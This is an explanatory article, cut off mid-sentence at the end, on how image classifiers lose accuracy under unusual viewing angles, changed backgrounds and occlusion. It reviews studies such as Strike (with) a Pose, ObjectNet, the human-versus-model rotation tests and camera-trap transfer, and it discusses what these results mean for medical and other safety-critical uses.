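# Brittleness of image-recognition models under changes of viewing angle and context, and what it means for medicine and other safety-critical uses

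## What does it mean to call an image classifier brittle?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "school bus", "teapot" or "melanoma". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which perform many steps of simple arithmetic using constants learned from example images. A classifier is brittle if it loses much of its accuracy when images change in ways that don't affect the correct label. For example, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) found in *Strike (with) a Pose* that a widely used classifier misnamed a school bus when they flipped it onto its roof.

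A classifier's error is a sign of brittleness only if a person could still label the object correctly. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) turned a hammerhead shark so that its head was out of sight, and the best network they tested labeled it as another kind of shark. They point out that a person would make the same mistake, so this error is not a sign of brittleness. Labeling a tank as a shield when it is turned by 90° is a sign of brittleness, because a person would still recognize the tank.

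### How a classifier gets from pixels to a label

To a computer a colour photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The network multiplies and adds these through many layers and ends with one score *s* for each label on the list. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

share of label *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))

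The label with the largest share is the answer, and the size of that share is the confidence score.

A network's weights start as random numbers. The training software runs a batch of labelled photographs through the network and computes a penalty for each, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* nears 0. The software uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to lower the penalty, changes all the weights slightly, and repeats this with the next batch, going through the whole collection many times. Nobody defines a bus for the network, so the weights can come to depend on anything in the pixels that helps lower the penalty, including the road under the bus.

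The confidence score is easy to misread, because softmax divides everything among the listed labels and keeps nothing back for "none of these". Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, trained networks to separate melanomas from ordinary moles and then ran images of two other skin conditions through them. The confidence scores on these came out about as high as on real melanomas. (Whether a stated 90% goes with being right nine times in ten is a separate property, called calibration.)

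### Convolutional networks, vision transformers and vision-language models

A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image, so the same filter responds to the same edge or patch of texture wherever it appears. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. This design gives the network some built-in tolerance for changes in an object's position in the frame, but none for changes in which side of the object is visible.

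A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and passes information between every pair of them, with learned weights determining how much each patch takes from the others. It has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network, so it has to learn more from its training data.

Vision-language models differ from both because they learn from images and text together. CLIP, an early and much-studied one, learned from 400 million images with captions. It converts each image and each caption into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists of matching pairs more similar. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a short caption for each label and picks the label whose caption has the list closest to the image's. The part that processes images can be a convolutional network or a transformer, so the three families overlap.

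Chat models that accept images are the other kind of vision-language model. They answer in free text, which makes them hard to score. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, listed all thousand class names in the prompt and asked the model to choose one. When the answer was not on the list, they replaced it with the listed name closest in meaning, as measured by a text model.

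### ImageNet and top-1 accuracy

The thousand classes come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers have used to compare classifiers since 2010. The commonly used version has about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers found the photographs by typing each category's name, its synonyms and their translations into image search engines, then paid online workers to confirm that each one showed the object.

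Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the network gives the correct label its highest score. The yearly ImageNet contest used a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which counts an answer as wrong only if the correct label is not among the network's five highest-scoring labels. Talk of "superhuman" vision comes from the contest's results. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning top-5 error as 28.2% in 2010 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human.

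Kisel and colleagues compared the families on 31,250 ImageNet images, first with the original labels and then with labels they had redone by hand.

| Model | Type | Top-1, original labels | Top-1, redone labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | vision transformer | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | convolutional network | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | vision-language, matches captions | 84.1% | 87.1% |
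| GPT-4o (2024 version) | vision-language, chat | 76.4% | 82.4% |

About 38% of the images showed more than one of the listed objects, and about 4% showed none. Relabelling removed nearly half of the chat model's deficit. So a top-1 score partly measures agreement with one collection's labelling habits, which models trained on that collection have learned.

### What a held-out test can promise

Developers never train on the test images, so a network can't score well on them by merely memorising its examples. The error on the test set is a sound estimate of the error on future images that come from the same process. ImageNet's training and test images were both collected by putting a list of English nouns into a search engine and paying a crowd of people to check the results. The statistical case for the estimate doesn't extend to images collected differently, such as photographs taken by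 a car at dusk.

Small differences in how test images are selected can noticeably change a classifier's measured accuracy. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set by following the original procedure. They used the same photo-sharing site, a similar period of uploads, and workers from the same marketplace doing the same task. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 83% to 72%. The drop was too large to be chance, since a test set of 10,000 images measures accuracy to within about one point. It is also unlikely that a decade of tuning models to the old test images caused it, because the newest models would then have lost the most. They lost slightly less than the old ones, and the ranking barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little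 harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to the old level. They called this sensitivity to the details of image selection "brittleness", and they found it without deliberately changing the viewing angle or the camera.

Other evidence comes from a game called "Name That Dataset", in which a network has to identify which collection an image came from. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports 84.7% accuracy on unseen images from three large and varied web collections, where guessing would give about 33%. The images in each collection therefore have features that identify their source. The score alone does not show whether those features are the subjects people photographed or something as trivial as image processing. Either way, a classifier trained on one source can depend on features that the next source lacks. Researchers have since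 run the same test on medical data, including 15 public collections of brain scans, according to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026).

### The kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on. Six kinds of distribution shift are relevant here.

Viewpoint is the position and direction of the camera relative to the object, so turning the object (changing its pose) has much the same effect as moving the camera. People rarely photograph a television from behind, as *Objaverse* (2022) observes, so image collections from the web contain few such views.

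Context is everything in the image other than the object, including the background, neighbouring objects, and even an ink line that a surgeon has drawn beside a mole. Occlusion means that part of the object is hidden behind something else or lies outside the frame. The people who checked ImageNet's images were instructed to accept partly hidden objects, so the collection contains some, but their number was not controlled.

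Image quality covers noise, blur, fog and brightness, which *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) applied to ImageNet photographs at several strengths. An equipment shift comes from a different camera, scanner or microscope. A population shift means that the people or things in the images are different, such as older patients or another country's lorries. *Artificial intelligence and skin cancer*, a medical review, notes that few public collections of skin images represent all skin types.

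Outside the laboratory, these kinds of change seldom occur alone. A clinic that replaces its specialised skin camera with patients' phones changes equipment, lighting, distance and background at once. Test sets also combine changes. For ObjectNet, online workers photographed objects against varied backgrounds, at varied rotations and from varied viewpoints, and its creators reported a fall in accuracy of about 40–45% from ImageNet. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that they ran the classifiers on whole cluttered scenes rather than on the part of the picture that held the object. If so, some of the loss may be unrelated to viewing angle.

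Researchers who want to isolate one cause of a classifier's errors often use computer graphics, where they can rotate a 3D model and keep everything else the same. But rendered images differ from photographs, and that difference could also affect the results. Alcorn and colleagues checked for this by first rendering their objects in ordinary poses, and the classifier did slightly better on the renders (83%) than on ImageNet photographs (77%).

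### Three measures of brittleness

The simplest measure of brittleness is the average accuracy drop, which is accuracy on ordinary images minus accuracy on changed ones. Across 38 networks, Abbas and Deny found a mean drop of 29.5 percentage points between upright and unusual poses. Interpreting a drop also requires knowing what guessing would score. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), a test of recognising places rather than naming objects, the chat model GPT-5.6 Luna got every trial right from the original viewpoint and 31% from a rotated one, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

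Worst-case accuracy is stricter, because an object counts as recognised only if the classifier is right under every change the tester permits. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) allowed only small rotations and sideways shifts of the picture, and an ordinarily trained ImageNet classifier still had a worst-case accuracy of 31%. Permitting more changes can only lower this figure. A tester who searches the permitted changes less thoroughly can miss failures and overstate the accuracy.

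Consistency asks whether the label stays the same across views of one object. For a sequence of views one can count the flips:

flip probability = (neighbouring pairs of views with different labels) / (all neighbouring pairs)

Flip probability can be measured without correct labels, but it doesn't measure accuracy, so a program that answers "chair" to every image has a flip probability of zero. Young and colleagues accounted for accuracy by sorting skin lesions that had been photographed several times into those the network got right every time, wrong every time, or right only some of the time. In one clinic's images, the network classified 24 of 79 lesions inconsistently, although the photographs came from the same setting and often looked alike.

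The measures can differ widely. Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 objects, each seen from 20 angles, and is right on 1,900 of the 2,000 images. The 100 errors could all come from five objects that it gets wrong from every angle, or each object could fail from exactly one angle. Accuracy is 95% either way, but the classifier recognizes 95 objects from every angle in the first case and none in the second.

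| | Five objects fail from every angle | Every object fails from one angle |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over all images | 95% | 95% |
| Objects recognised from all 20 angles | 95% | 0% |
| Objects recognised from at least one angle | 95% | 100% |

Worst-case accuracy, in the middle row, is what matters to someone who cannot choose the angle. It counts the objects that the model recognises from every angle, which is 95 in one case and none in the other. If every angle were equally likely, a single photograph would carry a 5% risk of error in either case, but in practice they are not. A lorry stopped across a junction shows the same side to every approaching car, and a patient who cannot turn over presents the same view at each examination. If that happens to be a view the model gets wrong, it can fail repeatedly despite its high average accuracy.

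Someone who can walk around the object has the opposite preference. A majority vote over three photographs from different angles always gives the right label if the model misclassifies each object from only one angle, but more photographs do not help if it misclassifies five objects from every angle. Worst-case accuracy should also be reported with average accuracy, because it counts an object missed from one angle in 20 the same as an object missed from all of them.

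Real classifiers fall between the two extremes. *Objaverse* tested a large version of CLIP on images of its 3D objects, each rendered from 12 random directions. CLIP was right on 29.1% of the images, but it recognised 52.3% of the objects from at least one direction. It failed to recognise nearly half the objects from any of the 12 directions, perhaps in part because the test had some 1,200 categories. It recognised the rest from a little over half of their directions on average (29.1 divided by 52.3). A robot that can move could take advantage of this variation by finding a better view. *Active Open-Vocabulary Recognition* (2023) found that CLIP's accuracy at the best viewpoint was about 40 percentage points above its average of 23.8%.

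Brittleness rates can also mislead when they count different things. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues used 2,744 images of 385 lesions and found a 7.5% probability that the predicted class changed between images of the same lesion. They call this high robustness, but the figure is not directly comparable with Young and colleagues' 30%, because it is a rate per image and theirs is a share of lesions. With about seven images per lesion and a 7.5% chance of a change at each image after the first, the share of lesions with at least one changed prediction could be as low as 7.5% if the changes all fell on the same few lesions, or about 37% if they fell independently.

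## How often do classifiers fail when an object is seen from an unusual angle?

Published estimates range from a loss of about 5 percentage points of accuracy to failure on 97% of images. Much of that spread comes from how the testers chose the views and what else they changed along with the angle, such as the object's size in the image.

### Objects in random poses

The 97% comes from Alcorn and colleagues, who bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best. Twenty of these were vehicles and the rest were street objects such as traffic lights. Their baseline is the network's accuracy on ordinary poses, where Inception-v3 classified 83.23% of views correctly. These views showed each object upright, turned in steps of 30° and at three distances.

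Six numbers describe an object's pose: its sideways position, height, distance from the camera, and three angles called yaw, pitch and roll. Yaw turns the object like a car on a turntable, pitch tips its nose up or down, and roll tips it onto its side. For each image, a program chose all six numbers at random, requiring only that the object's centre stay in view. Median accuracy over the 30 objects was 3.09%. Accuracy was about this low in bright, medium and dim light.

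Viewing angle alone can't explain the 97% failure rate. The program chose distances evenly from a range 28 units long, whereas in the ordinary views the camera was 4, 6 or 8 units away. An object twice as far away looks half as wide, so the object is small in many of the random images. Most of the correct answers came from the near end of the range. In other images, the edge of the frame cuts off part of the object. The study didn't compare the classifier with people, so the 97% may include images that nobody could label.

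A second experiment separates the causes better. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 random poses that the network had labelled correctly. For each pose, they tried 100 new values of each of the six numbers while keeping the other five fixed. The table gives medians over poses and objects.

| What changed | New values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
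| Sideways position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Height | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

When the distance stayed the same, changing the object's pitch or roll made recognition fail about as often as changing the distance did. So turning the object is enough to cause most of these failures, though it didn't cause all of the 97%.

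The right-hand column gives the smallest change, out of the hundred values tried, that produced an error from a typical starting pose. It does not show that a turn of 8° usually changes the label. The starting poses came from the few random poses that the network got right, and those lie in small patches surrounded by errors, so a typical starting pose had an error close by. Labels are much more stable for ordinary views, where the network got five in six images right even though neighbouring images were 30° apart in yaw.

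Ball-like objects give another hint about the role of angle. The network recognised them far more often across the whole range of poses. A ball shrinks with distance just as a bus does, but it looks much the same from every side. (Balls may also be easier to recognise when they are small, so this is only a hint.)

The wrong answers varied widely. The 30 objects together received 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, and even among errors with a confidence above 0.7, a typical object received 240 different wrong labels. The median confidence was 0.41 for right answers and 0.21 for wrong ones, so a low score was a sign of a possible error, but not a reliable one.

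Alcorn and colleagues also tested whether other networks fail on the same images. They took poses that Inception-v3 had mislabeled with a confidence of at least 0.9 and showed them to two more ImageNet networks. AlexNet got 99.9% of them wrong, and ResNet-50 got 99.4% wrong. AlexNet's result is weak evidence of a shared weakness, because it also got 99.67% of random poses of these objects wrong. The labels ResNet-50 chose are more informative, because in 27.7% of its errors it gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3, out of a thousand possible labels.

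All three networks are convolutional and were trained on ImageNet, so the experiment did not show whether other designs would do better. It also did not show how much rotation lowers accuracy when the object's size stays the same.

### Rotation at a fixed size

Abbas and Deny tested 38 networks on images of single objects, keeping each object centred and at one distance. They started from about 30 3D models and kept the 17 that ResNet-50 could name at least 90% of the time when the object was within 10° of upright. They then rotated each object through a full circle in 2° steps, about one axis at a time, in front of two fitting scenes and a plain grey background, which gave 27,540 images. They left out rotations that only produce ordinary views, such as turning a lorry about its vertical axis.

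The objects were so easy to recognize when upright that little besides rotation can explain the errors. Every network lost accuracy, from 14.5 points for the best to 45.5 for the worst. This was true of both convolutional networks and vision transformers, whether or not they were trained with human labels, though networks trained on far more images did better. The test's main weakness is that it used only 17 objects. Each counts for about 6% of the result, so a different choice of objects could move the figures by several points.

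Accuracy was lowest near 90°, possibly because a lorry facing the camera shows only its roof or underside when pitched by 90°, whereas at 180° its front is visible again, upside down. But unfamiliar sides can't be the whole explanation, because most networks did only slightly better when Abbas and Deny rotated objects in the plane of the image, which kept the same side visible throughout.

The training data for the best network, EfficientNet-L2, included rotated pictures. The network performed very well when the whole picture was rotated, background included, but it lost accuracy when only the object was rotated, whether or not new sides came into view. So training on rotated pictures had not given it a general ability to handle rotated objects.

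The model also made more errors on some objects than on others. It named a forklift correctly in all 100 combinations of two rotations, but at 90° it mistook a cannon for a harp or a guillotine, and in many poses it called a mountain bike a unicycle or a tricycle. Other researchers have since searched directly for the angles at which networks do worst.

Abbas and Deny gave CLIP captions containing words such as "flipped" or "upside-down". Compared with a larger set of general captions, these slightly raised CLIP's accuracy on rotated objects but lowered it on upright ones, so they are of limited use when the object's orientation isn't known in advance.

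#### What happens when rotation and size change together

Rotating an object freely about all three axes, instead of one at a time, cost the networks a further 6 to 16.5 points. Abbas and Deny then shrank the freely rotated objects by random amounts as well. Accuracy fell 24.5 to 78.2 points below its level on ordinary poses, and even the best network was right only 75% of the time. For most of the networks a simple rule predicted the result well:

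P(right when rotated and shrunk) = P(right when rotated) × P(right when shrunk)

Suppose a network correctly names 60% of rotated objects and 90% of shrunken ones. The rule predicts 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% when both changes apply. Accuracy would instead be 60% if every image that failed when shrunk also failed when rotated, and 50% if no image failed both ways. A result near the product means that the two kinds of failure are roughly independent, so whether the network recognizes an object after one change is of little use in predicting whether it will after the other.

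If the rule held for further changes, a network that still recognizes an object 90% of the time after each of five separate changes would recognize it 59% of the time after all five together (0.9⁵), and 35% of the time after ten such changes. Abbas and Deny tested the rule only on rotation and size, and leave open whether it extends to position or texture.

The rule helps to reconcile their moderate losses with the near-total failure that Alcorn and colleagues found. The random poses in the earlier experiment combined three rotations with changes of distance and position, so each image could be misclassified for several reasons. That experiment also used an older network.

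#### The smaller drop on real multi-view photographs

People rarely see objects in poses as extreme as a tank standing on its nose, so Abbas and Deny tested networks on the angles that occur when someone walks around an object. They took about 10,000 frames from videos in the Common Objects in 3D collection, which paid workers had filmed while walking in a full circle around each object. The test used ten categories, including toasters, bicycles, park benches and bananas.

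Average accuracy on the videos was 5.2 points lower than on photographs of the same ten categories from the second ImageNet test set, which Recht and colleagues built. Four of the networks did nearly as well on the videos as on the photographs. Accuracy on these categories had already dropped 10.4 points between the original ImageNet test set and the second one, so switching to a new set of ordinary photographs lowered accuracy more than switching from those photographs to videos filmed while walking around the object.

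Walking in a circle around a toaster mostly changes yaw, so it shows the back but not the underside, and the toaster stays upright. Some categories, such as broccoli, look similar from many sides. The 5.2 points are therefore a fair estimate for a camera moving among upright household objects, but a poor one for objects that have fallen over. The estimate could be too high or too low, because the two sets of photographs show different objects and were taken by different people.

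### Real photographs of objects in odd positions

Rendered images can show an object in any pose but are not photographs, and the photographic walk-around videos contain few unusual poses. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to collect photographs of household objects in unusual poses by giving online workers exact instructions for taking them.

A phone app assigned each worker an object to fetch and randomly selected which of four rooms to take it to, how to rotate it, and whether to photograph it from above, from the side or at 45°. To show the rotation, the app displayed a box with labelled faces, such as "front" and "top", turning into the desired position. Workers lined up the object with the box and could match the requested rotation to within about 20°. The app showed no example photographs because they might have steered workers towards one kind of chair or teapot.

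Nearly 6,000 workers submitted 95,824 images. Barbu and colleagues checked each one by hand and kept 50,000. They rejected many because workers who didn't have the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. The collection covers 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes, so a network trained on ImageNet can be tested on those without further training.

The drop of 40 to 45 points mentioned earlier comes from testing six networks, published between 2012 and 2018, on these 113 classes. The newer networks did better on both collections, but the gap in accuracy between the collections stayed about the same. These figures are historical, since all six networks were trained only on ImageNet.

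Barbu and colleagues examined how much angle and other factors contribute to the gap by comparing one network's accuracy in the best and worst settings of each factor. For this network, ResNet-152, the difference was about 20 percentage points for the object's rotation, 15 for the camera position and 15 for the room. They add that accuracy returns to nearly its ImageNet level when the test includes only the more favourable settings.

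These figures probably exaggerate the separate effects. Barbu and colleagues ranked the settings from best to worst within each class and then averaged over classes, which makes chance differences look like a real effect. Each class has about 160 photographs, or about 40 per room. ResNet-152 was right on 29% of images, and at that accuracy the best and worst of four equally easy rooms would be expected to differ by more than ten percentage points by chance alone. The claim that favourable settings restore the lost accuracy has the same weakness, because some settings look favourable only by chance.

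Barbu and colleagues' retraining experiment is better evidence that ObjectNet images are hard for reasons beyond an unfamiliar style of photograph. When they retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet images per class, accuracy on the shared classes rose by only ten points, from 29% to 39%. On 11 other image collections, training on eight images per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. With 64 ObjectNet images per class, accuracy reached 50%. Retraining more of the network might have raised it further.

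#### How much of the drop cropping removes

A second objection is that the networks received whole cluttered scenes. A network that answers "microwave" for a picture of a banana in front of a microwave is marked wrong, even though it has recognised an object in the picture. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, drew a box by hand around the labelled object in all 18,574 images of the shared classes and gave the networks only the contents of the box.

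Accuracy on the cropped images was 10 to 15 points above the published scores, which removes roughly a quarter to a third of the original drop. The code behind the published scores was not available, so Borji also ran both whole and cropped images through his own program, where cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. This gain was larger because his whole-image scores were lower than the published ones, perhaps because the original team had averaged the network's answers over several altered copies of each image.

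The true share is therefore uncertain. A gain of 25 points over the published scores would remove more than half of the drop, but Borji concludes that a large gap would remain. In his earlier paper, *ObjectNet Dataset*, he allows for a gain of at most 30 points and still expects a gap of at least 15.

The effect can be large for a single class. Accuracy on bananas, for example, rose from 26.88% on whole images to 70.3% on crops. Cropping removes the neighbouring objects, but it also enlarges the banana, because the program resizes every image to the same dimensions before the network receives it. Since networks are so sensitive to size, part of the gain may come from the enlargement.

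Mislabeled and unusually hard images account for some of the remaining gap. *ObjectNet Dataset* shows examples with wrong labels, including a pillow and a skirt, and others that are very hard for people, such as a tennis racket seen from an awkward side. In a preliminary test with seven people, Barbu and colleagues measured human accuracy at about 95%. They asked participants which objects were present in the scene. This was easier than the networks' task because participants could name several objects, while top-1 scoring allowed the networks only one.

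### People and models on the same images

To compare people and models fairly, both must answer the same question about the same images. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 objects without a background and offered two labels for each image, one of them correct, so guessing would score 50%.

The set had 147 images. Each object appeared once upright and once in a rotated pose that EfficientNet-L2 had classified correctly. For 45 of the objects, the set also included a rotated pose that EfficientNet-L2 had misclassified. It had classified the other six correctly in all 180 random rotations. The wrong label offered as an alternative also came from EfficientNet-L2. It was the network's incorrect answer if there was one, and otherwise usually its second-ranked label. For example, a dumbbell appeared with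 the alternative "honeycomb".

Twenty-four people, five vision networks and seven vision-language models took the test. Each vision network's answer was whichever of the two labels it scored higher. Six of the vision-language models were chat models, which received the two labels in a written question. The seventh, SigLIP, answered with the label it scored as more similar to the image.

| | Upright | Rotated |
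|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
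| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

Rotating the objects made no measurable difference to people's accuracy when they could look for as long as they liked (two seconds on average), but the five vision networks lost about 32 percentage points. The networks scored between 91% and 100% on the same objects turned by up to 10°, so the artificial look of the images does not explain the drop.

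An accuracy of 70.1% is worse than it sounds, because random guessing between two options would average 50%. If a model knows the answer for a share *k* of the images and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. This gives *k* = 40% for SWAG and 98% for people. These figures are only a rough guide, because the wrong options were tempting, and a model that often picks them can score below 50%, as Claude 3 Opus did. Answers outside the two options also counted as wrong.

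#### The bias from choosing images that had fooled a network

Nearly half of the rotated images were in the set because EfficientNet-L2 had misclassified them. Ollikka and colleagues left that network out of the comparison, but other networks tend to fail on the same images, so the selection still favours people. The five vision networks averaged 54.2% on the poses EfficientNet-L2 had misclassified and 80.0% on the poses it had classified correctly. People scored close to 100% on both.

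Even on the friendlier half, then, the networks trailed by nearly 20 points. One can also correct the mixture. Ollikka and colleagues estimate that EfficientNet-L2 fails on 14.5% of random poses, whereas such poses make up 47% of their rotated images. Reweighting the two halves gives

0.855 × 80.0% + 0.145 × 54.2% ≈ 76%

for the average vision network, which cuts the gap to people from about 32 points to 23. This is rough, because the 14.5% is really the accuracy drop that Abbas and Deny measured on a smaller set of objects. Nor does it remove the bias in the wrong labels, which came from a network in both halves and may tempt other networks more than people.

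#### What people can do in 40 milliseconds

Before the test without a time limit, all participants took a version with limited viewing time. Half saw each image for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150. Coloured squares then flickered for half a second, interrupting any further processing of the image in the brain. The two labels appeared after that, and participants had unlimited time to answer.

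At 40 milliseconds, people lost about 20 points on rotated objects compared with upright ones, and their 69.8% was close to the best vision network's score. At 150 milliseconds, people lost about 10 points. So people seem to need extra processing for a rotated object that they hardly need for an upright one. This fits much older experiments, including one from 1985 in which people took longer to name a sketched object the further it was turned from upright. The vision networks in the test can't do extra processing for rotated objects, because they do the same amount of computation on every image.

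People may have done slightly better on the untimed test because they had all already glimpsed the same images in the timed one. Ollikka and colleagues expect this advantage to be negligible, since the task is so easy without a time limit.

Similar scores could mean that a hurried person and a network see in similar ways. To check, Ollikka and colleagues compared which images each of them got wrong, using a measure called error consistency. Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share of agreement is

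*c*ₑ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Error consistency compares the observed share of agreement, *c*ₒ, with this baseline:

κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

Two observers who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means their failures overlap no more than expected by chance.

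The vision networks' errors were clearly more similar to one another's than to those of people who saw the images for 40 milliseconds. All the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognized it from its overall shape. People had trouble telling a rotated jellyfish from a lampshade, but the networks identified it correctly. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people who see an image only briefly rely on the object's structure, while networks rely on its details. This interpretation rests on a few examples, and they say that testing it would require changing texture and structure separately.

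Combining different people's answers may also have lowered the measured agreement with people. No one person saw every rotated image in the timed test, so each human "observer" in the calculation pooled the answers of three people, each with their own quirks.

#### Why Gemini's score needs care

The Gemini models are a clear exception to the general pattern. Gemini 1.5 Flash and people differed by about one percentage point, or roughly one of the 96 rotated images. Gemini's accuracy was also less than 5 points lower on the poses that EfficientNet-L2 got wrong than on those it got right, while GPT-4o's was 18 points lower. This was already the case in 2024, so a network need not be brittle under rotation.

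The test can't show why Gemini did so well. The 3D models came from a public website, and Ollikka and colleagues note that images of them may have been in Gemini's training data. Google had published too little about that data to confirm this or rule it out. A chat model also receives both labels before it answers, as a person does, and may use them to reinterpret the picture. But GPT-4o and the Claude models also received both labels and did worse.

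Rephrasing the question also changed scores slightly on the harder poses, lowering Gemini's from 95% to 91% and raising GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%. A few images triggered Gemini's safety filter and got no answer, so they were not counted.

A near-perfect score on this task is also weak evidence of how well a model makes harder judgements that involve a change of angle. To choose between "stretcher" and "matchstick", a model only has to name one isolated object. In *4MT-VLM*, the place-recognition test, the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna did little better than guessing when the viewpoint changed.

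## What happens when the background changes or part of the object is hidden?

Replacing an object's background with an unrelated one typically lowers a classifier's accuracy by 6 to 22 percentage points. Covering most of the object with other objects has lowered the accuracy of convolutional networks by 32 to 40 points. These figures are averages, and the worst background for a single object can reduce accuracy far more.

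### Wildlife cameras at new locations

Biologists monitor animals with camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures when something warm or moving passes. Pictures from one camera have nearly the same background, so they are a good test of whether a classifier has learned the animal or the place. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. They trained a convolutional network on images from ten of the cameras, then tested it on images the same cameras took on other days and on images from nine cameras not used in training.

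| Input | Accuracy, familiar cameras | Accuracy, new cameras | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 80.9% | 59.0% | 22 points |
| Only the box around the animal | 91.9% | 80.4% | 11 points |

Cropping halved the loss, so the scenery probably caused a good part of it. But the error rate on cropped images still more than doubled at new cameras, and background may not explain the rest. Some cameras used infrared light and others a white flash, and they pointed at the animals differently. In one cropped image, the network labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84.

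Training on more pictures from the same ten places barely helped. When Beery and colleagues used all the training images instead of a quarter of them, accuracy on cropped images from new cameras rose only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Increasing the number of training cameras from two to ten also made little difference, although they expected that using far more than ten would help.

Performance dropped much less at new locations for detecting animals than for identifying their species. A program that draws boxes around animals scored about 77% at familiar cameras and 71% at new ones, on a measure that counts both missed animals and false alarms. Using the most confident detection from each burst of pictures raised both scores to about 85%. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, therefore proposed using one general animal detector everywhere and training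 a small classifier on local images. They warned that accuracy can fall "catastrophically" in a new region, which also has species the classifier has never seen. Research on the problem continues, and *WildIng* (2026) uses the Southwest images together with pictures from the Serengeti to test how well models transfer between regions.

### Swapping the background behind the same object

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, put the same object in front of different backgrounds, which wildlife cameras can't do. They used ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect. A program cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another photograph, either of the same class or of a randomly chosen class.

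They also made background-only images by covering the object with a repeated strip of its surroundings. They avoided software that fills holes with plausible content because it might put an insect back on a flower. The table shows results for ResNet-50, trained either on all of ImageNet or only on images of the nine classes.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
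| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on another background of the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background of a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background alone | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Guessing | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The ImageNet network's accuracy was 20 points lower in the third row, where the background was unrelated to the object, than in the first. Only 6 of those points come from removing what the background reveals about the class. The other 14 were lost even when the new background came from the same class, so they come from cutting and pasting, or from details such as a bird that is too large for its branch. Across all the networks, the difference between same-class and unrelated backgrounds was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why ImageNet training gave the smaller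 difference. Training on finer classes reduced it by only 2.3 points, and using more training images hardly changed it.

Backgrounds can also slow learning when they are unrelated to the label. In *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions*, D'Amario, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) trained a network to tell dog breeds apart, assuming that a dog's breed has little to do with where people photograph it. The network learned from fewer examples when they blacked out the background. Centring the dogs and making them all the same size then hardly helped, so the background was harder to learn to ignore than the dogs' position and size.

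#### Why a helpful background causes rare errors

Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs of cows, all but ten taken in pastures, and 1,000 of seals, all but ten taken on beaches. A classifier that uses only the animal, and is right 90% of the time, gets 1,800 photographs right. One that uses only the background gets 1,980 right, so training for average accuracy favours the background, even though this classifier is wrong about every cow on a beach and every seal in a pasture.

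Using both kinds of evidence doesn't necessarily rescue the cow on the beach. If the two are independent, their odds multiply:

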